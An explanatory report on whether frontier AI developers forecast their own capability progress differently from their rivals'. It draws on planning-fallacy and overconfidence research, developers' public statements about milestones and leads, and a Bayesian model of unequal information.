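# Do AI developers forecast their own progress differently from their rivals' progress?

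## What would count as forecasting oneself and one's rivals differently?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the safety practices of nine leading companies: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are Chinese; Mistral, which is French; and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which are American or American-owned.

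AI developers often say when their own models will be able to do something (a self-forecast) and occasionally say when a competitor's will (a rival forecast). A company could be good at one and bad at the other. It might expect its own work to go faster than it does while assuming that competitors will be slow, and so believe it has a lead that it doesn't have. It might also be too pessimistic about itself, or misjudge everyone by the same amount. No study has directly measured which of these happens, and most of the available evidence bears on only part of the question.

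### What developers forecast

Some forecasts concern a capability milestone, meaning a stated ability that a model either has or lacks on a given date. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In *Research acceleration* (2026), dated September 6, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself chose the milestone, wrote the definition and took the measurements. A milestone can also be numerical, such as a model's time horizon, which is the length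 of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Other forecasts concern release dates. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces a September 2026 post in which Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, revised some of these dates. Sottiaux wrote that working with OpenAI's Astra model had raised productivity so much that the company would ship some of what it had planned for mid-2027 at its DevDay event, about six months early. The post doesn't name the products, but it suggests that developers' forecasts of their own progress can also err by being too late.

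Some claims are about a lead, meaning how many months one developer reaches an ability before another. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that is strikingly good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies such dangers, said competitors could take six to 18 months to release similar models (Euronews, 2026).

Forecasts like these also matter for safety planning. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on what it will do as its models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI acted on one in August 2026, when it confined Astra to higher-security research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might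 have critical hacking abilities. A developer that crosses a threshold sooner than it expected has less time to get the safeguards ready.

### Measuring the difference

Forecast error is the actual date minus the forecast date, in months, so it is positive when the event came later than forecast. Self-rival asymmetry is a forecaster's error about itself minus its error about a rival. It is positive when the forecaster overestimated its own progress relative to the rival's.

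In a hypothetical case, a developer expects its own model to reach a milestone in 12 months and its rival's model to reach it in 18. Both models reach it in 15.

- The error about itself is 15 − 12 = +3 months.
- The error about the rival is 15 − 18 = −3 months.
- The asymmetry is +3 − (−3) = +6 months.

The developer believed that it had a lead of six months. Its real lead was zero.

If F is a forecast date and T is the true one, the asymmetry is (T_self − F_self) − (T_rival − F_rival). This rearranges to (F_rival − F_self) − (T_rival − T_self), which is the lead the developer believed it had minus the lead it actually had. So a developer's claim about its lead counts as evidence even when it gives no dates, provided that someone can later measure the actual lead.

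The asymmetry alone doesn't show which forecasts were wrong. A developer could also get +6 by finishing six months later than it predicted while forecasting its rival perfectly, or by forecasting itself perfectly while its rival finishes six months earlier than predicted. The table below therefore shows both errors. All the cases are invented, and all figures are in months.

| Case | Forecast (self, rival) | Actual (self, rival) | Errors (self, rival) | Asymmetry | Believed lead | Real lead |
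|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagines a lead | 12, 18 | 15, 15 | +3, −3 | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Too early about everyone | 12, 18 | 15, 21 | +3, +3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Behind by more than it thinks | 12, 9 | 18, 10 | +6, +1 | +5 | −3 | −8 |
| Level, but thinks itself behind | 12, 9 | 15, 15 | +3, +6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The developer is too optimistic about its own progress in all four cases, but its forecasts favor it over the rival in only two. In the second case, it overestimates how fast the whole field will move, but its forecast of its position relative to the rival is exactly right. A company's long record of missed deadlines is therefore weak evidence that it forecasts itself and its rivals differently, unless that record is compared with its record of forecasting its rivals' progress.

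### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for several different mistakes. Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is thinking one's performance is better than it is, as when a student believes that five of their quiz answers were right but only three were. Overplacement is overrating one's performance relative to others', as when a student expects to have come top but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too sure, which in forecasting means giving too narrow a range of uncertainty.

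For a forecast of dates, a positive error about oneself is overestimation, and a positive self-rival asymmetry is overplacement. Moore and Healy measure overplacement as the believed difference between two people's scores minus the actual difference, which is the same calculation as above with scores in place of dates. By their count, roughly 64% of empirical studies on overconfidence examined overestimation and only about 5% examined overplacement, although a search for "better-than-average" found another 146 articles. Much overconfidence research therefore does not measure overplacement, which is the quantity that matters here.

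A developer whose forecasts are too early as often as they are too late can still be overprecise, meaning too sure of each one. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, notes that when people give ranges they are 90% sure of, the truth falls inside as little as half the time. Developers' public statements are hard to score for overprecision. Graham's range of six to 18 months is commendably wide, but the press account gave no probability for it, so an outcome of five months or 20 wouldn't settle whether the range was too narrow.

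A forecast that gives only a deadline, such as "by September", is even harder to interpret. Suppose a company is 90% sure of meeting each of a series of deadlines and meets half of them. It may have expected the work to finish too early, or it may have had a sensible central date but allowed too little for bad luck. Moore and Healy similarly criticize the most popular experimental method, in which people say how sure they are of single answers, because it cannot separate overestimation from overprecision.

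Overestimation and overplacement can point in opposite directions. In Moore and Healy's experiment, people who took very hard ten-question quizzes got 0.71 answers right on average but thought they had got 1.50. Yet on hard tasks people also tend to think they are worse than others. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which participants put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6% on average, though the true average across all participants must be around one half. This pattern may not require vanity or modesty, only that people know even less about others than about themselves. The last row of the table shows the same pattern with dates.

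The third row has a rough real-world counterpart. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said that its new model's performance on standard reasoning tests suggested a path about three to six months behind the best models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model in April 2026 and put the gap at about eight months. If both figures described the same thing, the asymmetry would be between +2 and +5 months.

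DeepSeek's estimate was about reasoning, while CAISI's combined nine benchmarks from five fields, including hacking and software engineering. The choice of tests made a large difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing results, which counts in its favour, but it is also an American agency grading a Chinese competitor. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* is more favourable to DeepSeek and finds its estimate broadly consistent with a US lead of roughly seven months. All of these figures estimate the present gap, and a company could judge that gap well but still forecast badly. The case does show that a company's admission that it is behind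 doesn't prove its estimate is modest.

### Why the two forecasts might differ

If someone did find a steady positive asymmetry, at least three explanations would be possible, and they would call for different remedies.

One reason developers might forecast their own progress and their rivals' differently is bias, which skews a forecast even when the forecaster has the relevant facts. The bias most often suggested is the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to finish on schedule despite knowing that similar projects usually ran late.

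Another is unequal information. A developer can watch its own training runs, but it mostly sees a rival's work only after the rival chooses to show it. The release lag, the time between a developer having a model internally and the public seeing it, can be long. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back for four months. Sottiaux described Astra as probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage while outsiders couldn't use it. If a rival has a four-month release lag, a developer that judges it only by its public models will date its abilities about four months too late, simply because it can't see the internal ones. In the invented case above, that would more than explain the three-month error about the rival, but not the developer's three-month error about itself.

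A company can also be more pessimistic about its own progress than about its rivals', because it knows all about its own failed experiments and broken hardware and hears little of anyone else's. Moore and Healy mention studies of negotiators under a deadline, in which buyers and sellers each thought the time pressure would hurt them and help the other side. AI developers might feel the same about a chip shortage or a new regulation that affected them all.

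The remaining explanation is strategic speech, where a company says what serves its interests. An early date for one's own milestone may please investors. Strategic speech could distort forecasts about rivals in either direction, depending on the audience, because a distant rival makes a company look strong while a close one makes its warnings more urgent. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reports that, a week after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told an audience that Mythos was "not a special model", that other companies would soon have equally capable ones, and that Chinese open-source models would match it within a year and a half. Clark's message was that the world must get ready, and claiming a long lead would have weakened it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* mentions the common complaint that AI companies'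 ominous talk about their own products is also a form of marketing hype.

In principle, an experiment could separate the effects of strategy, information and bias. Paying forecasters for accuracy and keeping their forecasts private should remove most of the strategic effect. Giving them the rival's internal results should remove the information effect. Any remaining asymmetry would plausibly be bias. Nobody can run this experiment on real competitors, because they would be very unlikely to share their internal results.

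### The evidence one would want

The closest example is a laboratory experiment in which Moore and Healy had 82 participants take 18 short quizzes. Before and after each quiz, participants gave a probability for every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant on the same quiz. The payment rule rewarded honest best guesses, so participants had little reason to boast. Each quiz produced a matched pair of forecasts and two actual scores to check them against.

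The equivalent for AI would be one developer forecasting, on a single date, when it and a named rival will each reach the same milestone. Using one forecaster cancels any general optimism about AI, as in the second row of the table. Using one date means that both forecasts draw on the same news, and using one milestone avoids comparing a hard goal for one company with an easy goal for another. Someone would then have to use the same test to determine when each company reached the milestone. The comparison would also need many pairs of forecasts, since a single asymmetry of +6 could be luck.

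The examples above show why pairs like this are scarce. OpenAI gives March 2028 as the date for its own automated researcher and no date for anyone else's. It also defined its research intern milestone itself, so even an outsider trying to add dates for rivals would struggle to say when Anthropic or Google reached the same point.

Anthropic's statements about Mythos have the opposite gap. Graham and Clark were forecasting when others would match something Anthropic already had, so there was no self-forecast to make. The rival forecast is still useful on its own. If the error about oneself is set to zero, the asymmetry equals the rival error with its sign reversed. For example, if the first similar model had arrived after four months instead of Graham's minimum of six, the asymmetry would have been at least +2 months. But that would test only how well Anthropic judges others.

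Even when a forecast is clear, it can be unclear when it has come true. Graham spoke of competitors releasing "similar" models. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said OpenAI was already finalizing a model like Mythos and would offer it only to a small set of companies. His forecast could look much too late or about right, depending on whether OpenAI counts as catching up when it has the model, when a few chosen customers get it, or when anyone can buy it.

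## What do studies of people and firms lead us to expect?

For decades, psychologists have compared how people predict when they will finish a task with how they predict when someone else will, and economists and management researchers have studied how people judge their chances against competitors. Most of the participants were students or volunteers doing small tasks, so the results can only suggest what to look for in AI companies.

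### How people predict their own finishing times

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports the classic experiments on the planning fallacy. In one, the researchers phoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honors thesis and asked when they would hand it in. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only about 30% finished by their best-guess date. The researchers also asked when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished even by that date.

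Students who forecast later dates still tended to finish later. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. If AI developers resemble these students, adding a typical delay to their forecast dates would make more sense than ignoring those dates.

The same researchers found the pattern in three more studies with smaller tasks.

| Task | Average forecast (days) | Average time taken (days) | Finished by their forecast |
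|---|---|---|---|
| Honors thesis (Study 1) | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Academic project (Study 2) | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other personal task (Study 2) | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School project (Study 3) | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| Computer tutorial (Study 4) | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

The averages leave out anyone who still hadn't finished when the researchers last checked, including four of the thesis students, so some of the true delays were longer. Even without them, the tasks took on average between 18% and 84% longer than forecast. An AI project forecast to take 12 months would take 14 to 22 if it slipped in the same proportion, although there is no reason to expect the proportion to be the same.

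The students might have given early dates just to make a good impression. To check this, the researchers told some participants in Study 2 that the purpose was to test how accurate their predictions were. These participants were as optimistic as the rest. Participants also seemed to believe their predictions, since on average they were 74% sure of finishing their academic projects on time. However, at least one other experiment has found that the optimism disappears when people make their predictions anonymously. Both results could be right, since knowing that someone will check a forecast is different from knowing that nobody can trace it. AI developers publish their dates under their own names, so the impression they make could matter more than it did for the students.

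Participants in Study 2 who had an external deadline for an academic project forecast that they would finish in 5.9 days. They took 11.0 days, and the deadline was at 12.9. About 80% met the deadline, but only 39% met their own forecast. An AI company might similarly meet the date it promised customers but finish well behind its internal plan. Its public record would then make it look like a better forecaster than it is.

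### Plans for oneself, track records for others

Psychologists usually explain the planning fallacy by distinguishing two ways of forecasting. People taking the inside view think through the steps of the project at hand and add up the time each should take, while those taking the outside view ask how long similar projects took. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the fallacy in 1979, suggested that people rely too much on the inside view.

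In Study 3, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while making a forecast. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about what might go wrong and 7% were about past projects. The students could remember being late before, but they blamed their own late projects on causes that were more temporary, and more specific to that one project, than the causes they gave for a friend's. A developer could likewise blame a model's delay on a data center fault that it has since repaired.

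Study 4 tested whether thinking about the past would make students' forecasts more accurate. Students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when each of them finished. Some students just made a forecast. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, and this made little difference. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described a plausible way that could happen. On average, this third group forecast 7.0 days and took 7.0 days.

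That removed the bias but didn't make the forecasts more accurate. The typical error was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who had received no prompt. Some prompted students had become too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of students who were still too optimistic. A company's forecasts could likewise have an average error of zero and still poorly predict when any particular model will arrive.

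Study 5 is the closest to the question about rivals. Buehler and colleagues recruited 123 observers and showed each one the deadline and own forecast of a student from the unprompted group in Study 4. Some observers also saw the student's plans, some saw the student's account of past finishing times, and some saw both.

The students doing the task forecast that it would take 5.5 days on average, and the observers forecast 8.5. It actually took 6.8. The average forecast error (actual minus forecast) was therefore +1.3 days for people's own work and −1.7 days for someone else's, an asymmetry of +3 days. The observers weren't more accurate than the students. Ignoring direction, they missed by 2.7 days on average and the students by 1.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

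The notes people made while forecasting fit the idea that they use plans to forecast their own progress and track records to forecast other people's. Only 2.4% of the students doing the task mentioned past experience, compared with 48% of the observers. Observers were also about four times as likely to mention possible problems. But track records can't be the whole explanation, because observers who saw only the student's plans still forecast 8.0 days. Buehler and colleagues suggest that observers thought about obstacles because they were judging whether someone else's forecast was believable.

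The observers' pessimism also depended on the task. The students remembered usually finishing such work about a day before the deadline, but they finished this tutorial considerably earlier, so anyone who relied on their record would have predicted too late a date. Buehler and colleagues expect outsiders to predict too early a date when a project goes more slowly than the person's earlier ones. Similarly, an AI developer that relied on a rival's past pace would forecast too late a date if the rival was speeding up, and too early a date if it was running into new difficulties.

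Study 5 also differs from the AI case because its observers weren't forecasting their own work. The experiment compares two groups of people, so it doesn't show that any one person had both biases. The observers had no reason to want the students to be slow, either.

### Judging competitors

AI developers compete with the rivals whose progress they forecast, and experiments on competition suggest further mistakes they might make. *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999), the best known of these experiments, tested whether businesses fail because their founders overrate their skill relative to competitors. Collins's *Overconfidence* describes how the experiment worked.

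In each round, players learned how many places a market had and whether skill or a random draw would decide their ranking. They then chose, without talking to each other, whether to enter. Entrants who ranked high enough to get a place shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. The entrants' combined profit therefore fell by $10 for each entrant beyond the number of places, reaching zero when there were five extra. Players took the skill test, a set of logic puzzles or trivia questions, only after the last round.

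More players entered when the ranking depended on skill than when it was random. Since each extra entrant cost the group $10, industry profits were lower in the skill rounds. The players had also forecast how many people would enter, and earned money for being right, so they had some reason to think about crowding. *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2015) reports that players in the skill rounds expected to make money themselves while the other entrants lost it.

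Camerer and Lovallo recruited some players by telling them that the experiment would involve sports or current-events trivia, which attracted people who thought they were good at trivia. Even more of these players entered, and the entrants lost money overall in most rounds. Camerer and Lovallo called the mistake reference group neglect. The players seemed to compare themselves with people in general, even though their opponents had also volunteered because they expected to do well.

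People can be right about how their ability compares with the average and still misjudge a competition. In the first experiment by Cain and colleagues, 160 people took an easy quiz and a hard quiz, then chose which one to compete on for a prize. The 53 who chose the hard quiz thought they had answered 5.52 of its ten questions correctly and that the average participant had answered 5.00. The actual averages were 4.23 and 3.61. They overestimated both scores but were nearly right about their advantage, which they put at 0.52 questions and which was really 0.62. But this was their advantage over all 160 participants, and their average advantage over the others who chose the hard quiz was zero by definition. A frontier developer impressed by its own researchers faces the same problem, because the few companies it needs to beat have also hired exceptional researchers.

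Schüßler (2018), in *The Influence of Overconfidence and Competition Neglect on Entry into Competition*, tested reference group neglect directly. Some participants competed against everyone and others only against people who had also chosen to compete. Detailed feedback made people's beliefs about performance more accurate, but they still disregarded who their opponents were. Only the weaker performers overestimated themselves and underestimated the competition, while strong performers did the reverse. We should therefore be cautious about applying the result to frontier developers, which are the strong performers in their industry.

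People may also pay more attention to themselves than to their rivals. In *What Competition?* (2007), Moore, Oesch and Zietsma studied entrepreneurs, professionals who had considered starting a firm but hadn't, and participants in a market-entry experiment. All three groups based their decisions mainly on how competent they thought they were and gave relatively little weight to the strength of the competition.

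Making people think about their competitors may not help. Cain and colleagues ran a second experiment in which half of the participants estimated other people's scores and choices before making their own choice. About 65% of them chose the easy quiz, compared with 64% of those who chose first. In the earlier experiment, participants expected more people to choose the easy quiz, and most still chose it themselves. Cain and colleagues conclude that people do think about their competitors but believe they themselves are better. If so, a developer could follow its rivals closely and still misjudge them.

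### Hard markets attract too few people

Research on market entry has also found cases where too few people compete. Collins reports that Moore, Oesch and Zietsma found too many entrants only when an industry looked easy to compete in, and too few when it looked hard. Cain and colleagues found the same pattern in their first experiment, where 107 of the 160 participants chose the easy quiz. Those participants' expected winnings averaged $2.52, about half the $5.09 average for those who chose the hard quiz.

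Records of new firms in 118 American industries agree with the experiments. Industries where people felt they understood how to succeed had more start-ups for their size, even after allowing for perceived barriers to entry. This is only a correlation, and many other things affect where people start businesses.

Building frontier AI is very hard. Difficulty alone should tend to make developers underrate themselves relative to their rivals, and their forecasts might even be too generous to those rivals. Moore and Healy's statistical model produces this underrating without any bias. But companies choose to build frontier AI, and the people who choose to compete at something hard are mostly those who think they are good at it. Cain and colleagues point out that these two effects can cancel out on hard tasks.

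So the experiments don't clearly predict that AI developers will overrate themselves relative to rivals. But they suggest that a developer is more likely to favor itself when forecasting a milestone that feels routine, such as the next version of an existing model, than when forecasting an automated researcher.

### Would a company make the same mistakes?

It would be reasonable to expect an AI company to forecast its own work better than students forecast when they will finish their theses, because the company has professional staff, records of earlier projects and a great deal of money at stake.

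Some evidence suggests that professionals underestimate how long projects will take. Buehler and colleagues mention an earlier study in which power station engineers consistently underestimated how long teams of technicians would take to overhaul equipment. They also cite the Sydney Opera House, which its planners expected to finish early in 1963 but which opened in 1973. Large projects are weaker evidence of bias, though, because their backers may deliberately give early dates and low costs to win approval. An AI company that is raising money may also make optimistic forecasts deliberately.

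Founders also tend to be very confident. Cain and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 3,000 entrepreneurs in which 81% put their chance of success at 70% or more, and a third said they were certain to succeed. AI companies may attract similarly confident people.

Making forecasts in a team doesn't seem to help. A 2005 paper by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin, summarized in the British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, found that discussing a task as a group led people to focus on reasons for success, such as their teammates' apparent ability. The researchers suggested combining individual forecasts instead. For an earlier thesis, *The planning fallacy and group predictions* (2002), Messervey gave groups a puzzle, told them how long it had taken before and offered to pay them for finishing quickly. The groups still underestimated the time, and discussion made them more optimistic.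 The payment rewarded speed rather than accuracy, as most companies arguably do with their project teams.

Good records should be more useful, if the company applies them. In an overview for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler describes reference class forecasting, in which the forecaster lists similar past projects, plots how long each one took and compares the new project with them. Buehler reports that this has made forecasts for large construction projects more accurate, so organizations that make the comparison thoroughly may improve their forecasts, even though accuracy did not improve in Study 4.

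An AI developer could try this with the planned and actual dates of its earlier models, but it would be hard to decide which projects are similar. If the new model uses much more computing power and a new training method, staff can argue that the old delays don't apply.

Listing what could go wrong is easier but less promising. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, had people describe how a task might go badly, but this didn't change their forecasts. Another team had reported that students made more realistic predictions after listing reasons they might do poorly on an exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not reproduce that result. This is a reason to doubt the remedy, but not the planning fallacy itself.

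In *On the psychology of self-prediction*, Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014) studied adults outside universities, including shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home project. Asking people to consider obstacles first didn't make their predictions more realistic. They relied too heavily on how strongly they intended to do the work. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which researchers told some people that their help with a student's project was crucial. This made people predict they were more likely to take part, but had little effect on whether they did. An AI company's determination to reach a milestone by a certain date may similarly affect its forecast more than its progress.

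AI developers have one clear advantage over the people in most of these experiments because they can test any model that a rival releases, so they should usually know roughly where they stand against it. Moore and Small (2007) found that errors in comparing oneself with others shrink when people get accurate information about how the others performed. Testing helps less with forecasts, which also depend on the rival's unreleased models and secret plans.

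The biggest difference between the students and AI developers may be the work itself. The students knew how to do their assignments and mainly misjudged when they would finish. AI developers often don't know how they will reach a milestone, so a discovery could bring it forward by months. Their own models can also speed up the work, as Sottiaux said Astra had done at OpenAI, while students writing theses in 1994 had nothing comparable.

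The prediction to test is that frontier developers predict dates that are too early for their own progress and too late for their rivals' progress. There is fairly strong evidence that people expect to finish their own work earlier than they do, and teams seem to be no better. The evidence that the dates people predict for rivals are too late is much weaker. It comes mainly from studies of observers who weren't competing with anyone and from market-entry experiments that didn't ask for dates.

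## Could the forecasts differ without any bias?

An unbiased developer could still forecast its own progress differently from its rivals' progress, because it knows more about its own work. When people know little about something, it makes sense to guess that it is typical. A developer will therefore tend to guess that its rivals are progressing at a normal pace, even when it can see that its own work is going unusually well or badly.

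### How weak information creates a false lead

Moore and Healy turned this idea into a mathematical model of people taking a quiz. Each person starts with a prior, which is the score they expect before seeing the questions. After the quiz they also have a signal, meaning a rough sense of how well they did. The signal is right on average but contains random error, so the best estimate lies between the two:

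estimate = prior + weight × (signal − prior)

The weight is a number from 0 to 1. People should give a reliable signal a weight near 1 and a poor signal a weight near 0.

Suppose an AI developer starts by expecting any frontier company to gain 10 points a year on an invented scale of progress. It gives a weight of 0.8 to signals about its own work and 0.4 to signals about a rival's. If both companies really gain 20 points and the signals are accurate on average, the developer's average forecast is 10 + 0.8 × (20 − 10) = 18 points for itself and 10 + 0.4 × (20 − 10) = 14 points for the rival.

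| Real progress of both | Estimate for itself | Estimate for rival | Believed lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 14 | +4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | −2 |

The believed lead is 0.4 × (real progress − 10), where 0.4 is the difference between the two weights. The developer thinks it is ahead when real progress is above 10 and behind when it is below 10, even though its real lead is zero in every row.

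The same estimates also make the forecast dates wrong. Suppose a milestone is 20 points away. In the fast case, both companies reach it in 12 months, but the developer forecasts about 13 months for itself and 17 for its rival. Both forecasts are too late, and the self-rival asymmetry is almost +4 months. In the slow case, both companies take 48 months, but the developer forecasts 40 for itself and 30 for its rival. Both forecasts are too early, and the asymmetry is −10 months.

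This gives a way to tell unequal information from the planning fallacy, which would make a developer's dates for itself too early. If two companies progress equally fast, the model's average errors about them always go in the same direction, so dates that were too early for the developer and too late for its rival would need another explanation. But a developer that is falling behind can make both errors without any bias. If it gains 5 points while its rival gains 20, the model predicts that it will expect 6 for itself and 14 for its rival.

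### Where the weights come from

In Moore and Healy's original version, people have no separate information about others and judge them by their own experience. Someone who found a quiz easy can infer that it was probably easy for everyone, but some of their success may have been their own skill or luck. The model has three variances, which measure how widely something is spread. S is for how easy quizzes are, L is for how individuals differ from the average and E is for the error in a person's sense of their own score. With normally distributed values, the weights on a person's signal are:

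- for their own score, (S + L) ÷ (S + L + E)
- for someone else's score, S ÷ (S + L + E)

The second weight is always smaller, because people can't learn about another person's particular skill or luck from their own experience. If S = 4, L = 4 and E = 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.4. A developer that had only its own progress to judge its rival by would therefore make the estimates in the table.

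Real developers get some information about their rivals, which should reduce the false lead. If this developer also had a noisy signal about its rival, with an error variance of 12, and combined all its information correctly, its false lead in the fast case would fall from 4 points to about 2.

The false lead should also shrink as the developer learns what to expect. If it raised its prior from 10 points a year to 18, another 20-point year would create a false lead of only 0.8 points. If its prior is right on average, false leads in fast years and false lags in slow years cancel out. Unequal information therefore explains a temporary asymmetry better than one that lasts for many years.

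Expectations can still lag when progress speeds up. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast 24 in case the pace had picked up. Weeks later METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, though the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

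*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Cotra's forecast was therefore too low, but the change of tasks makes it hard to say by how much.

### Does the model fit how people behave?

Moore and Healy's own quiz experiment fits this explanation well. Before each quiz, participants expected an average of 5.36 correct answers out of ten, both for themselves and for someone else. On easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their own scores (8.64, against an actual 8.86) but overestimated their advantage over the other person by 0.48 questions. On hard quizzes, they underestimated that advantage by 1.36 questions. Other things being equal, each extra question participants got right raised their estimate of their own score by 0.86 and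 of the other person's by 0.31.

Participants saw the real scores after every round, but their errors were no smaller after 18 rounds. Each round used a new quiz of unknown difficulty, so they had to start guessing again. Developers may face a similar problem whenever the field adopts a new training method.

In *The End of Overconfidence*, Krueger and Heck simulated 5,000 cases in which people's estimates of their own scores tracked actual scores more closely than their estimates of other people's scores did. The simulated people overrated themselves relative to others on easy tasks and underrated themselves on hard ones, as real people do. Unequal information could therefore be enough to produce the pattern, though motives may still add to it. Moore and Healy say their theory can't explain some effects of motivation, such as people becoming less optimistic about their performance as a task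 approaches.

Grieco and Hogarth (2008), in *Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance*, tested the model in four experiments and found consistent support for only half of it. In the first, 52 people answered 20 questions with either two possible answers each (easy) or five (hard). The easy group averaged 13.5 correct answers but guessed 11.7, while the hard group averaged 8.4 but guessed 10.8. People's estimates of their own scores followed this pattern in all four experiments, as the model predicts.

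To see how people compared themselves with others, Grieco and Hogarth offered them six pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had a 50% chance of winning. In the other, the chance depended on how the person ranked in the quiz, so someone who had beaten 80% of participants would have an 80% chance. The model predicts that people who took the easy quiz would prefer to bet on their rank and those who took the hard quiz would avoid it. On average, the easy group bet on their rank 2.6 times out of six and the hard group 3.2 times, and neither result was reliably different from an even split. But with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

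Grieco and Hogarth then told people their own scores, but not others'. The easy group now bet on their rank 3.8 times out of six, and the hard group only 1.7 times. People seem to have taken a surprisingly good score as a sign that they had beaten others, even though the others had taken the same easy quiz. This result is the most relevant to AI developers, because they regularly see detailed scores for their own unreleased models but not for their rivals'. A developer might take an unexpected jump in its scores as evidence of a lead when its rivals' scores have jumped just as much.

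The remaining experiments gave mixed results. The second again showed no sign that people overrated or underrated their rank. In the third, people could bet on their rank or take another bet with exactly the same chance of winning, which they were told. Those who ranked in the top half mostly chose the stated odds, and those in the bottom half mostly bet on their rank. Both groups seem to have guessed that they ranked closer to the middle than they did, as the model predicts.

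In the fourth experiment, people ranked four options instead of choosing between two. They strongly avoided betting on their rank after both easy and hard quizzes, although 73% of them said they were about as skilled as the others. The model doesn't explain this. How confident people seem about their position can depend heavily on how researchers ask them.

### What a developer knows about itself

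The model's central assumption, that people know more about themselves than about others, is clearly true of AI developers. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided information that included measurements from each stage of training, the computing power used, test scores for internal models and forecasts of how a future model would perform, according to a passage from the assessment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

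METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so competitors can't see it. Anthropic described the redactions as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. With the internal models included, the estimated pace is about 1.9 times the earlier one. A rival relying on public evidence could therefore predict too late a date for Anthropic's next models, simply because it had missed the acceleration.

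This information is valuable but far from perfect. METR estimated overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a private August report, put its own acceleration just below two times but considered a higher figure plausible. A developer should therefore give its signals a weight below 1, even for its own work.

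Inside knowledge can also make a developer more pessimistic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from public tests with the lengths of tasks that models complete in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A developer that judged its own model by messy everyday work and its rival's by public test scores could easily believe it was behind.

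### Predicting a large model from small ones

Developers can also forecast a model's performance before they train it. They train a series of small models and measure each one's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They then plot loss against computing power, fit a curve and extend it to the amount of computing power planned for the new model.

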